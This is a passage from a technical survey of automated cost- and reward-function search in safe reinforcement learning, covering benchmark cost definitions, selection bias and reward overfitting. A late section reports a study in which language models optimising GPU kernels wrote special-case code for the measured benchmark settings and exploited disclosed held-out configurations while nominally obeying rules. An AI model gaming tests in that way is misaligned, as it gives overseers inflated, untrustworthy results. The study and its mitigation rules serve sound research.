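is the worst violation on the way from $s$ under the policy that avoids violations best. If it is positive, no policy can stay safe from there. To estimate it without recorded accidents, PROCO learns a model of how the robot moves and simulates what would have happened next. It trains several such models and assumes the worst of their predictions.

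The simulation still needs a rule that recognises an accident. A language model writes the rule from a verbal description of the constraint and is told to make it stricter than the description requires, so that states close to an accident also count as unsafe. The stricter rule helps because prediction errors grow with every simulated step, and a robot bound for an accident reaches a wider unsafe zone in fewer steps.

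Two checks replace the usual fitness score. A candidate rule must flag every one of up to 100 recorded unsafe examples, and the share of safe data it flags must lie within a range the researchers choose. If the rule fails either check, the language model receives the results and tries again. Testing a rule doesn't require training a policy, so each attempt takes very little computation.

The next table shows Xue and colleagues' results from adding PROCO to three existing offline learners on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. An agent counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1, which corresponds to a total cost of 10 per episode, so a "safe" agent can still commit some violations.

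| Learner | Safe tasks, alone | Safe tasks, with PROCO | Average cost, alone | Average cost, with PROCO | Average reward, alone | Average reward, with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 2 | 8 | 6.99 | 1.44 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 | 12 | 4.96 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| FISOR | 0 | 15 | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Costs fell sharply, and rewards fell to between a quarter and a half of their former level. Safety was much worse when the researchers left out either the instruction to be strict or the checks against data. PROCO gave similar results with GPT o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro but was less safe with DeepSeek R1. When the data contained as many violations as the original dataset, PROCO still reduced cost but also lowered reward, so it is mainly useful when the records contain few accidents.

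### Who supplies the score

Language models have made candidates much better than random programs. The searches still differ in where they get the judgement that ranks those candidates.

| Method | What ranks or accepts a candidate |
|---|---|
| AutoCost | the benchmark cost, then reward |
| Eureka, R2E | the benchmark's task score |
| RF-Agent | the benchmark's task score, with the language model's estimate guiding the search |
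| EvoNav | a fixed rule on recorded runs, then measures of trained policies |
| REvolve | people's choices between videos |
| Gran Turismo | a vision-language model's choices, with comments from a person |
| RDA, ERA-U | a vision-language model's ratings of video frames |
| LEARN-Opt | measures written by a language model |
| E2CFD | a fitness score written by a language model |
| PROCO | labelled data and a range set by people |

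One advantage of a benchmark score is that an engineer can read its definition and work out what it omits. The score applies the same standard to every candidate, so a search can exploit the same omissions in every round.

People can object to behaviour that nobody thought to measure, but their judgements take time. Comparing every pair among the 40 policies of a single BIRD search would take 780 judgements. The Gran Turismo experiment suggests a less time-consuming approach, in which a model makes the comparisons and a person comments only on each round's winner.

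A vision-language judge can rate every policy, but only on what its inputs show. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found RDA less consistent on tasks such as helping a patient, and suggests that video does not show clearly enough whether the robot has succeeded. The BIRD judge was also least accurate on high-scoring policies. On a scale from 0 to 1, its ratings of these policies differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, nearly twice its error on the others. This matters because a search relies on the judge most when several candidates already look good.

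When a language model writes both the candidate functions and the score used to test them, the same mistake can appear in both. E2CFD gives the model the same descriptions of the task and the safety requirement for both jobs. If the warehouse description includes the circles on the floor but not the people who walk between them, the cost function and the score will probably both leave those people out.

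## What a benchmark's safety cost measures

AutoCost avoids that last problem because it scores its candidates with a cost that the test environment supplies. But people wrote that cost too, and they meant it for comparing learners, not for a search to optimise.

### Circles, pillars and speed limits

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe five kinds of object that a Safety Gym robot may have to avoid: hazards, pillars, vases (small blocks that represent fragile things), gremlins (moving objects) and, in one task, buttons that the robot should not press. By default, each cost is 1 when the unsafe event it tracks occurs and 0 otherwise.

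For their experiments, Ray and colleagues merged these into a single cost of 1 for any step on which anything unsafe happens. A robot that hits a gremlin while standing in a hazard incurs the same cost as a robot that is only standing in the hazard. The list of violations also changes with the difficulty level. At the easier of the two levels with constraints, the goal task includes one vase and the box-pushing task includes one pillar. Hitting either incurs no cost at that level, but the same collision is a violation at the harder level.

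*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) kept most of these objects and added other constraints, including speed limits for running robots and permitted ranges for the finger joints of a robot hand. It describes the speed cost as the magnitude of the robot's velocity. However, *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on speed-limit tasks in the related Omnisafe library and describes a cost of 1 for each step above a threshold. The published results fit the second description, since an ant trained without constraints had an average cost of about 958 in episodes of 1,000 steps.

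Each of these rules leaves out something an engineer would probably want to know.

| What triggers the cost | What makes no difference to it |
|---|---|
| Being inside a marked circle | the robot's speed, or whether anything there could come to harm |
| Touching a pillar | the force of the contact, or damage to the robot |
| Touching or moving a vase | whether the vase would have broken |
| Exceeding a speed | how far over the limit the robot is, or how close it is to anything else |
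| Bending a finger joint too far | how far outside the range it is, or what the hand is holding |

The pillar rule can even assign a lower cost to more dangerous behaviour. A robot that hits a pillar at full speed and bounces off within one step has a cost of 1, while one that leans gently on it for ten steps has a cost of 10, so a search that minimises this cost would favour the crash.

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints do not fully cover the considerations that matter when people and machines work together. They also warn that results may not transfer to complicated real applications.

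### Adding the robot's health

Gu and colleagues built another benchmark, Safety-MuJoCo, partly to take account of the robot's own condition, such as whether it falls or bends a joint past its limit. Their cost for a one-legged hopping robot is

$$c=\alpha\sum_i a_i^2+c_{\text{health}},$$

where the $a_i$ are the motor commands and $\alpha$ is a weight. The health term is 0 while the robot's height, its angle and the rest of its state stay within set ranges, and 1 otherwise. The walking humanoid has a similar term for its height. In another task, where a humanoid has to stand up, the cost includes the forces on its body, which the Safety Gym costs omit.

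The other five tasks have neither a health term nor a force term. In four of them the cost is just the motor effort, and in the fifth it is the distance of the robot's body from a target height. Gu and colleagues explain that a lower effort cost means the robot uses less energy. Limiting energy use is reasonable, but it isn't what most people mean by safety.

Adding terms also makes the total harder to interpret. With an indicator cost, a total of 10 means ten unsafe steps. With the added terms, a hopper with the same total may have spent nearly ten steps on the ground, or it may have stayed upright and pushed hard. It can also offset the cost of a fall by moving more gently afterwards.

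### Same average, different worst episode

Benchmarks usually report the average total cost per episode, and many different behaviours can produce the same average. For example, three warehouse robots, each tested for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, could all average 20 steps in violation per episode. The first clips the edges of circles on 20 separate steps in every episode. The second takes 20 steps to cross one circle in every episode. The third has no violations in 98 episodes, but in the other two it sits inside a circle for all 1,000 steps.

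| Robot | Average cost | Episodes without cost | Average cost of the worst 5% | Average longest run of cost steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips edges | 20 | 0% | 20 | 1 |
| Crosses one circle | 20 | 0% | 20 | 20 |
| Occasionally gets stuck | 20 | 98% | 400 | 20 |

A search that ranked candidates by average cost could not distinguish these robots. The worst-5% column shows conditional value at risk, which Ray and colleagues mention as an alternative constraint, along with a limit on the probability of a high total. By either measure, the third robot would be the dangerous one, but by number of clean episodes it would be the safest by far. The right measure depends on what the circle represents. If it marks a wet patch on the floor, two bad episodes in a hundred may be acceptable, but if it marks the space in front of a fire exit, a robot parked there for a whole episode is much worse than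 one that clips the edge.

The last column is a simple form of the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), a metric that dates from 2024. It addresses the objection that a total does not show how the cost built up. It is the length of the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost in each episode, averaged over the episodes. EMCC can reverse a ranking based on average cost. If the first robot clipped circles on 30 separate steps instead of 20, its average cost would be higher than the second robot's, but its EMCC would still be 1, compared with 20 for the second robot.

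EMCC separates brief violations from long ones, which is useful when harm grows with exposure, as with heat or radiation. It is less useful for collisions, where the worst impact may last a single step. In this simple form it is also an average, so the robot that crosses a circle every time gets the same score as the one that occasionally gets stuck.

Both numbers also depend on when an episode ends. If the simulator stops each episode at the first violation, the average cost becomes 1 for the first two robots and 0.02 for the third, although none of them drives differently. EMCC falls to the same values. Dividing total cost by total steps corrects this for the first robot if it clips a circle every 50 steps, since one violation in 50 steps is the same rate as 20 in 1,000. It doesn't correct it for the third, because its bad episodes now end before the long stay that made them so bad.

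Ending an episode early can also hide a failure at the task. In a speed-limit task that stops when the robot falls over, a robot that falls within 25 steps cannot exceed a cost limit of 25, however fast it was going.

### During training or afterwards

A robot that learns in a real warehouse can hurt people before it has finished learning. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs in training divided by the number of steps, as well as the cost of the final policy. With a limit $d$ and episodes of $T$ steps, the average training episode satisfies the limit if the cost rate $\rho$ satisfies

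$$\rho\,T\le d.$$

Their limit was 25 per 1,000-step episode, so the permitted rate was 0.025. They trained the simpler robots for 10 million steps, so a robot could take 250,000 unsafe steps and still comply on average.

The benchmark's designers chose a cost rate over a total cost to compare training runs of different lengths, although a long run can dilute the effect of a bad start. They also concede that a learner whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady learner, even though the steady one is clearly preferable.

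Learners can rank differently on final cost and cost rate. Across 18 Safety Gym environments, TRPO-Lagrangian, a close relative of PPO-Lagrangian, finished training with 1.8% of an unconstrained learner's excess cost over the limit, compared with 2.6% for PPO-Lagrangian. But its cost rate over the whole of training was higher, at 26.5% of the unconstrained learner's, compared with 24.5% for PPO-Lagrangian. These gaps are small and come from three random seeds per environment, so they are weak evidence about which learner is better. They do show that a claim that one learner is safer needs to specify whether it refers to the end of training or the whole of it.

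AutoCost's search used only the safety cost measured after training. This is sensible in a simulator, where a violation harms nobody. An engineer training a physical robot with the cost function the search found would also need to know the safety cost during training.

### Under the limit

Many papers then classify a policy as safe if its average cost is at or below the limit. Ray and colleagues recommend ranking every agent that fails the constraint below every agent that satisfies it. They argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost does not make the system meaningfully safer.

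This is plainly true for some costs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) say in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* that a limit on an episode's total suits costs like energy use, where only the sum matters, but that preventing accidents and damage requires the constraint to hold at every step. A limit of 25 collisions per episode is better understood as a standard setting for comparing learners than as a saturation point.

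The verdict can also exaggerate small differences. Ji and colleagues report these averages for the Safety-Gymnasium task in which the simplest robot drives to a goal past hazards, with a cost limit of 25. RCPO is another Lagrangian method.

| Learner | Reward | Cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.99 | 22.87 | complies |
| RCPO | 13.90 | 24.66 | complies |
| CPO | 20.52 | 27.44 | breach |

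CPO and RCPO differ by fewer than three unsafe steps per thousand, measured over ten evaluations with several random seeds. Another set of evaluations could easily have reversed the two verdicts. Yet the recommended ranking puts CPO last, with almost 50% more reward than RCPO.

Even a cost of zero is hard to interpret without the reward. In the hardest goal task for the four-legged Doggo robot, seven of the eight constrained learners recorded a cost of 0.00. Those seven earned rewards between 0.02 and 0.09, while the unconstrained learner earned 42.04, so they almost certainly avoided the hazards by staying near where they started.

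### Zero on average and zero in every state

He and colleagues set the cost limit to zero, which removes several of these difficulties. They also claim that strictly satisfying a zero limit on expected cost is equivalent to safety in every state. If so, an ordinary constrained learner, which controls only average cost, could provide the step-by-step safety that Zhang and colleagues want for preventing accidents.

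When costs are never negative, nothing can offset a violation, so a violation with any positive probability makes the expected total positive. For $\gamma$ above 0, it follows that

$$J_c(\pi)=0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \Pr\nolimits_\pi\big[c(s_t)=0\text{ for every }t\big]=1.$$

The claim is therefore correct, but only if the cost is never negative and the expectation is exact. An experiment measures an average over a limited number of episodes, so a policy with rare violations can pass the test by luck.

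An average total close to zero gives a weaker guarantee than an average of exactly zero, and how much weaker depends on the cost function. Under an indicator cost, any episode with a violation has a total of at least 1, so if the true average total is 0.01, at most one episode in a hundred contains a violation. This bound doesn't hold for the hazard cost in AutoCost, which measures how deep inside the circle the robot is. A robot that goes one centimetre into a hazard for one step per episode also averages 0.01, with distances in metres, but it violates the constraint in every episode. A curve that looks flat at zero is therefore weaker evidence of safety under a depth cost than under an indicator cost. For the same reason, AutoCost's totals are not directly comparable with those of papers that use the default indicator.

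Zhang and colleagues try to get closer to safety in every state by constraining the expected future cost from each state the agent visits:

$$Q_c^\pi(s_t,a_t)\le\delta\quad\text{for every }t.$$

The limit $\delta$ is 0.1 in all of the paper's tasks. With $\gamma=0.99$, a certain violation 100 steps ahead adds 0.37 to the expected cost, so the constraint rules it out. A one-in-four chance of the same violation adds only 0.09, which is acceptable. The constraint applies at each state, which makes it stricter than one limit for the whole episode, because a good start can't offset a bad situation later. But it still limits only the average cost from each state.

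In the equivalence, "every state" means every state that the policy reaches from the given starting states in the given simulator. The result no longer applies if somebody moves the robot to a corner it would never have entered. Safety Gym shuffles the layout at the start of each episode, so a zero cost there is much stronger evidence of safety than a zero on one fixed floor. But it does not vary the robot's weight or the accuracy of its sensors, and a heavier load could lengthen the braking distance enough to carry the robot into a circle. The benchmark *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) can apply such changes repeatably by disturbing the motor commands, the sensor measurements and the robot's inertia.

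The equivalence holds for any nonnegative cost, including a cost of zero everywhere, under which every policy counts as "safe". It means that a policy with zero average benchmark cost incurs no benchmark cost at all. Whether that policy also avoids harm depends entirely on how well the designers chose $c$.

### The case for simple costs

The designers had good reasons to keep their cost functions crude. Ray and colleagues point out that papers on safe exploration before *Safety Gym* (2019) used different environments and evaluation procedures, so it was hard to tell which methods worked. OpenAI released Safety Gym as a standard way to compare them. *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark built partly on Safety Gym, makes the same argument for evaluating every algorithm on one platform.

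An indicator also requires little knowledge of the task. Someone has to decide what counts as a violation, but not how many vases equal one collision, or how quickly danger grows as a robot approaches a pillar. The simulator can compute the indicator with a simple check at each step. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of binary cost and the same threshold in six tasks, from balancing a pole to driving a car, to test whether learners could reach zero cost without task-specific adjustments. A carefully designed cost would have made that test less convincing, because success might have come from the cost's design rather than from the learner.

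This case is strong for comparing learners. The same omissions apply to every learner, so they probably barely affect the ranking unless one learner happens to hit pillars harder than the others. The case is weaker when a search uses the same number as its fitness score, because the search cannot select for anything the number leaves out.

Ray and colleagues respond to the broader objection that a constraint only moves the problem of stating what people want from the reward to the cost. They argue that designers can learn costs from human judgements, just as they learn rewards, and that a separate cost should carry over between tasks more easily than a reward. Their example is a rule against striking a human, which applies whatever the robot is building. Safety Gym's closest equivalent is the cost for touching a gremlin, but AutoCost's experiments used only hazards and pillars.

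## How selection inflates a safety score

Even if the benchmark cost measures exactly what the designer cares about, a search can return a cost function whose perfect score does not repeat on new episodes. The search tests each candidate on a limited number of episodes and keeps the ones with the best results, and some of those scored well by chance.

### Zero violations in a finite test

If a policy violates the constraint in a fraction $p$ of episodes, and the episodes are independent, it completes $n$ episodes without a violation with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

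$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A warehouse robot that stays out of the circles for 100 episodes may still enter one in up to 3% of episodes. Any policy with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record. Lowering that bound to one in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean episodes. These bounds follow the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember whenever a report gives a complication rate of zero.

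The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If only 40 of 1,000 clean episodes were on floors with a narrow gap between two hazards, the bound for such floors is about 7%, compared with 0.3% overall.

A more familiar way to calculate a margin of error, from the spread of the results, fails when every episode has a cost of zero, because the spread is then zero and so is the margin. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) shows that a bound based on the spread needs an extra term, because a policy whose average cost is over the limit can also produce a run of identical results.

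AutoCost does not report how many episodes each candidate's score is based on. Each round of training used 30,000 steps, which is 30 episodes if an episode lasts the usual 1,000 steps. If a score came from a single batch of that size, a score of zero would be compatible with a policy that commits violations in almost 10% of episodes.

Testing a cost function also means sampling training runs, because each run produces a different policy. When all five of AutoCost's runs for one combination of learner and environment end with a safe policy, the exact formula still gives an upper bound of 45% on the rate of unsafe policies. Pooling the nine successful combinations outside the search task gives 45 runs and lowers the bound to about 6%, but this assumes that all nine have the same failure rate and leaves out the combination that failed.

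### Fifty candidates, a hundred episodes

Suppose a search chooses among 50 policies, each trained under a different cost function, and every policy violates the constraint in 2% of episodes. If the search tests each policy for 100 episodes, each has a $0.98^{100}\approx 13\%$ chance of recording no violations. On average, between six and seven of the 50 will record none, though none of the policies is safe. The chance that at least one policy records no violations is 99.9%.

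Longer tests help only with violations that are frequent enough to show up. The table gives the expected number of policies with no recorded violations, out of 50 that all have the same true violation rate.

| True violation rate | 100 episodes each | 1,000 episodes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| 0.5% | 30.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.1% | 45.2 | 18.4 |

The rule of three no longer holds for a policy that someone picked because its record was clean. If all 50 policies violate the constraint in 4% of episodes, there is a 57% chance that at least one will complete 100 episodes without a violation. The rule would then wrongly put that policy's violation rate below 3% with 95% confidence. A bound that covers all the candidates at once corrects for this, and *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses one for a similar choice. For 50 candidates, the 3 in the rule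 of three becomes 6.9.

Luck cannot explain all of AutoCost's success. If chance alone had produced the zeros, each stage of 50 would have had about the same number, but the number rose as the search went on.

### Breaking ties by reward

When many candidates have a clean record, AutoCost picks the ones with the highest reward, which may favour the least cautious. Imagine that 25 of the 50 cost functions produce careful policies, which violate the constraint in 0.1% of episodes, and 25 produce bold policies, which earn more reward but violate it in 3%. After 100 episodes each, about 23 careful policies and one bold policy will have a clean record. Bold policies make up only a twentieth of the clean records on average, but there is a 70% chance that at least one has a clean record and is therefore chosen for its higher reward.

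The example depends on higher reward coming with higher risk. This is often the case in Safety Gym, where the searched cost made both learners safer but lowered their reward. But a policy can also earn more reward because its training happened to go well, in which case choosing by reward does no harm.

AutoCost also uses this rule to choose parents, so any tilt towards boldness can build up from one stage to the next.

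Testing the winner again after selection removes most of this inflation. In the example, a bold winner would have only a 5% chance of getting through another 100 episodes without a violation. He and colleagues in effect ran such a test when they trained new agents under the winning cost function in the original task, and those agents also converged to zero violation. The winner's score was therefore probably not badly inflated, though violations in a fraction of a percent of episodes could have escaped notice.

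### When the search reuses its test

So far, each candidate has been tested on newly drawn episodes. Many benchmarks instead test every candidate on the same fixed set of instances, such as 100 particular warehouse floors. Each result then gives the search some information about those floors, which later candidates can exploit. Adaptive data analysis is the branch of statistics that studies this problem, and *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) gives a compact version of its main bound.

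Measure the feedback in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether the new candidate beat the old one. Each possible sequence of answers leads the search to a particular next candidate. With $k$ bits of feedback there are at most $2^{k+1}$ candidates that the search could ever propose, and all of them are fixed, in principle, before anyone draws the floors. For any one of these candidates, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its average score on $N$ floors exceeds its true score by more than $r$:

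$$\Pr[\text{measured}-\text{true}>r]\le e^{-2Nr^2/B^2},$$

where $B$ is the range of possible scores. Adding up this chance over all $2^{k+1}$ candidates and setting the total equal to a small number $\beta$ gives

$$r=B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2+\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\beta$, no candidate's measured score is inflated by more than $r$. This bound grows as the square root of the ratio of feedback bits to test instances, regardless of how sophisticated the search is or what anyone intended.

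A search that receives one bit of feedback in each of ten rounds needs about 530 test instances to keep the possible inflation below a tenth of the score range, at 95% confidence. If it instead receives three full-precision numbers per round, as in Gallego's experiments, it needs about 67,000 instances.

A perfect safety record is a special case. Using $(1-p)^N$ in place of Hoeffding's inequality, the same argument gives an upper bound on the violation rate of about

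$$p\approx\frac{3+0.7\,(k+1)}{N}.$$

This bound is the rule of three, 3/n, with 0.7 added to the numerator for each bit of feedback. After 20 bits, finding no violations on 100 reused floors is consistent with a true violation rate as high as about 16%.

The formula shows how much it matters whether a search like AutoCost reuses its floors. Choosing five parents out of 50 takes about 21 bits, and the search made that choice six times. If it had tested every candidate on the same 1,000 floors, a candidate with no violations could still have a true violation rate of up to about 9%. With 1,000 new floors for each of the 350 candidates, the bound falls to about 0.9%, because it only has to cover the candidates that the search tried. Safety Gym draws a new layout for each episode, so AutoCost probably tested its candidates on new floors, unless its program repeated the same random seeds.

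These are worst cases, but Gallego also proves that a search can reach this rate of inflation. Suppose there are 12 equally common types of warehouse floor and the test contains 48 floors. By chance, some types appear in the test more often than others. The search groups the types into six pairs. For each pair, it tries a candidate that does better on one type and worse by the same amount on the other, and checks whether this candidate outscores a neutral one. The result shows which type is more frequent in the test. After six comparisons, the search can build a candidate that does better on the more frequent type in every pair and worse on the less frequent one. Its true score equals the neutral candidate's, but in Gallego's simulation its measured score was higher by up to 14% of the score range.

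This works only if a candidate can detect which type of floor it is on. If every floor is practically unique, a candidate that responds only to particular floors gains almost nothing, because those floors are very unlikely to recur.

### Rewards that suit one learner

Even with unlimited test episodes, a reward can score well because of the learner it was tested with. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, call a reward overfitted if some other reward does worse with the tested learners but better across a wider range of learners, settings and environments. They measured how common such overfitting is in the food-and-water grid world, where the true score is again the number of steps without hunger.

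They gave each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst one of nine reward values and left out reward functions that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196. For each function, they trained ten agents with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of every action, and added up the true score over all 2,000 training episodes. They repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates. In another experiment, they compared four learning algorithms on 107 reward functions that experts had written by hand.

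If a reward that was good in one setting was good in every other, the rewards would rank in much the same order in each setting. Booth and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of rewards the same way, −1 when they order every pair in opposite ways, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| What changed | Rewards | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
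| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Learner, PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Learner, the other five pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

A $\tau$ of 0.07 means only about 53 or 54 of every 100 pairs have the same order in both settings. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 new training runs per setting, agents trained with this reward scored about 94,000 on average at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 at 0.99.

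Some of the disagreement between rankings must be noise, since each score averaged only ten agents. The retests give an idea of how much. One reward had scored about 232,000 with the learner DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 new runs with each learner, it averaged about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap had shrunk by almost half but was still very large. Some shrinkage was to be expected, since Booth and colleagues had singled out this result for the size of its gap.

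The same effect appeared among the winners of the search. When Booth and colleagues retested the reward that had ranked first at a discount factor of 0.8, it averaged about 88,000 over 1,000 trials. The reward that had ranked first at 0.99 averaged about 107,000 when tested at 0.8. In two of 18 such comparisons, the winner was no better than the reward that had ranked first at another discount factor. A search that trains ten agents per candidate and keeps the best of 5,196 candidates will sometimes pick the wrong reward.

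The true score in these experiments covered all of training, so a reward could score badly just because the agent learned slowly from it. AutoCost scored only the final policies, which may make its results less sensitive to the learner's settings.

### Experts designing rewards

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning do the same job by hand. Most were doctoral students, and all came from four American research universities. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learner and its settings for the food-and-water task, and had to train at least three agents before submitting the best combination. They received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

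Participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards. To check for overfitting, Booth and colleagues trained three standard learning algorithms on every reward each participant had tried. They counted a submitted reward as overfitted if one of the participant's discarded rewards beat it by at least 20,000 with at least one algorithm. By this measure, 15 of the 22 eligible participants (68%) had overfitted.

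This definition is generous, because a reward can fail it by doing badly with a learner its designer never meant to use. A stricter measure, which compares averages over all three learners, gives 11 of 24 (46%). By either measure, the problem was common after only a few trials, in a task where any of the available learners could have learned directly from the true score.

Sixteen of the 30 participants also submitted a reward that did not describe the task correctly. Booth and colleagues found this by computing the best policy under each reward for different positions of the food and water. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever. Like most of the others, this participant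 had ranked the states from worst to best without considering how the rewards would add up over time. Trying the reward with another learner would not have fixed this error, because a better learner would only have found the wrong policy more reliably.

### What two learners add

AutoCost uses two learners, which guards against costs that suit only one of them. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had reacted very differently to the hand-made costs, so their success under the same searched cost is some evidence that it suits more than one learner. Using two learners also makes a candidate less likely to score zero violations by luck, because both policies must have none. If each policy violates the constraint in 2% of episodes and is tested on 100 episodes, both will show no violations less than 2% of the time. Among 50 such candidates, about one would score zero by luck, compared with six or seven if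 only one learner were used.

He and colleagues used the same discount factor, learning rates and network sizes in every experiment. Booth and colleagues' results suggest that these settings can matter as much as the choice of learner. A simple check would be to retrain both learners under the final cost function with a different discount factor, which would take a few more runs but no new search.

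Two learners are also a small sample. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both improve a policy in small steps, using fresh experience from that policy. PPO and A2C share this approach, and their rankings agreed more than those of any other pair in the food-and-water experiments. Success with both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian is therefore weaker evidence of success with a different kind of learner, such as one that reuses old experience.

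### Programs that fit their benchmark

The danger is greater when the search can write programs. Gallego studied three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) that optimise GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics chip. Of the 22 tasks, 10 came from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography.

In each round, the model saw the best kernel so far and detailed measurements of the latest attempt, and wrote a new version. The search kept this version only if its score improved. The score combined the kernel's speed in a small set of configurations (usually three), such as different problem sizes. If any output was wrong, the score was zero. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego tested the winner once on a configuration whose results the search had never used.

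Of 65 searches, 53 produced a kernel at least 5% faster than the original on the measured configurations. But in 16 of those 53 (30%), the kernel was less than 5% faster, slower than the original, or wrong on the held-out configuration. The table lists the reasons, with one example of each.

| Why the win did not carry over | Cases | Measured speed-up | Held-out speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special code for the measured settings, neglected code for others | 9 | 8.14× | 0.90× |
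| Faulty code that the search never ran | 2 | 36.5× | wrong output |
| A strategy suited to the statistics of the test data | 3 | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| No room for improvement on the held-out configuration | 2 | 1.40× | 1.01× |

In the first example, one parameter was 2 in every measured configuration. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for that value, which it called "the benchmark case", and left slower general code for everything else. The parameter was 3 in the held-out configuration, so it ran the slower code. In the third example, the measured data were spread evenly, but Gemini's method of dividing the work lost its advantage when most of the data fell into a few groups.

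The last row of the table is harmless because the hardware was already working near its limit, which leaves 14 wins with a real flaw. A fourth mechanism does not appear in the table because it let kernels pass. Three task descriptions accidentally disclosed the held-out configuration, and four winners contained special code for it. Those four winners did very well on the held-out test, but the test no longer showed whether they would work on anything else.

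Nobody had asked the models to cheat, and the simple search just kept whatever scored higher. The rules even required the models to write code that read each setting at run time instead of hard-coding it. The kernel with the fast path complied with this rule because it read the value at run time before checking whether it was 2.

To test whether disclosure had caused the special code, Gallego ran new searches on those three tasks with each model, using both the original description and one that omitted the held-out configuration. With the original descriptions, four of the nine winners had special code, prompted by the description, for the held-out configuration. With the edited descriptions, none of the four did. One model still guessed a held-out value because it was a published standard, but it optimised the code for every value equally, so its kernel worked well.

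The effect on the held-out scores is less clear. Seven of nine winners passed with the original descriptions and eight of nine with the edited ones. In one task, GPT-5.5's held-out speed-up fell from 2.31× to 0.68× when the description no longer disclosed the configuration. Gallego takes this as evidence that the disclosure had hidden a failure. That is plausible, but the other two models did much better on the same task without the disclosure, and each result comes from a single search.

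Results vary a good deal from one search to another. Gallego repeated three of the searches run with Claude Opus 4.7. One repeat gave the same kind of general solution as before, one failed on the held-out configuration by almost exactly the same amount as before but for a different reason, and the third found no improvement. The 30% failure rate is therefore rough. The individual mechanisms are better established because each can be checked in the code.

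From these cases Gallego draws six rules for held-out tests:

- Check that the task description does not disclose the test.
- Do not draw the test from a short public list, because a model can guess it.
- Do not rely on instructions that forbid special cases.
- Scan the code for suspicious conditions, but do not treat a clean scan as proof.
- Measure performance on the held-out test as well as correctness.
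- Report why each failure happened, and not only how many there were.

The fourth rule comes from a kernel with no special condition in its code that ran 2.1 times as fast as the original on the measured configurations but a third as fast on the held-out one. It used a routine that was quick when called three times per thread but exhausted the chip's fast memory when called 15 times. The fifth rule is based on eight of the nine kernels with neglected code, which gave correct output on the held-out configuration but ran slower than the original.

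### What a small cost function can memorise

The cost function found by AutoCost can encode far less than a GPU kernel. Its 41 parameters occupy 164 bytes at 32-bit precision. Its only inputs are eight lidar readings, so it cannot look up the floor, task or robot and treat the ones used in the tests as special cases. The evolutionary search was also never given a description of the tests, so there was nothing to disclose.

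A cost function can also fit the statistics of the test without singling out any particular instance. The ring of high cost around each hazard only had to be wide enough for the braking distance of the one robot in the search, so it may be too narrow for a heavier one. Gallego's result about practically unique floors doesn't rule out this kind of fitting, because it covers only candidates that single out particular instances. A cost function that responds to a general feature, such as how crowded the floor is, can still fit the average crowding in the test.

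A small network can also be wrong about situations that did not arise during the search. If the robot never had obstacles close by on all eight sides, selection did not shape the cost for those readings. A network with only four hidden units cannot contain an isolated error the way a program can contain one faulty constant, but its output far from the tested readings is still an extrapolation.

The policy can also memorise. In AutoCost, each policy network has two layers of 256 units, with more than 65,000 weights between them. If training used only a few floor layouts, the policy could memorise them whatever the cost function. Changing the layout in every episode is the natural defence.

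Costs written by language models are much closer to Gallego's kernels, because they are programs and can contain special cases. The model may also know the standard Safety Gym tasks from its training data, so a held-out test on another well-known benchmark task would be weak evidence. E2CFD's hazards never moved, so its test also covered only one floor. Tests that randomly vary the hazards' size and spacing and the robot's weight would be harder to anticipate. They should record reward as well as violations.

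## When high scores come with unsafe behaviour

Held-out tests catch overfitting because a lucky or narrowly fitted policy does worse on episodes that the search never used. They don't catch misspecification, where the policy achieves what the score measures but not what the designer wanted. The high score then recurs on new floors, with new learners and over any number of episodes.

### More tests with the same score

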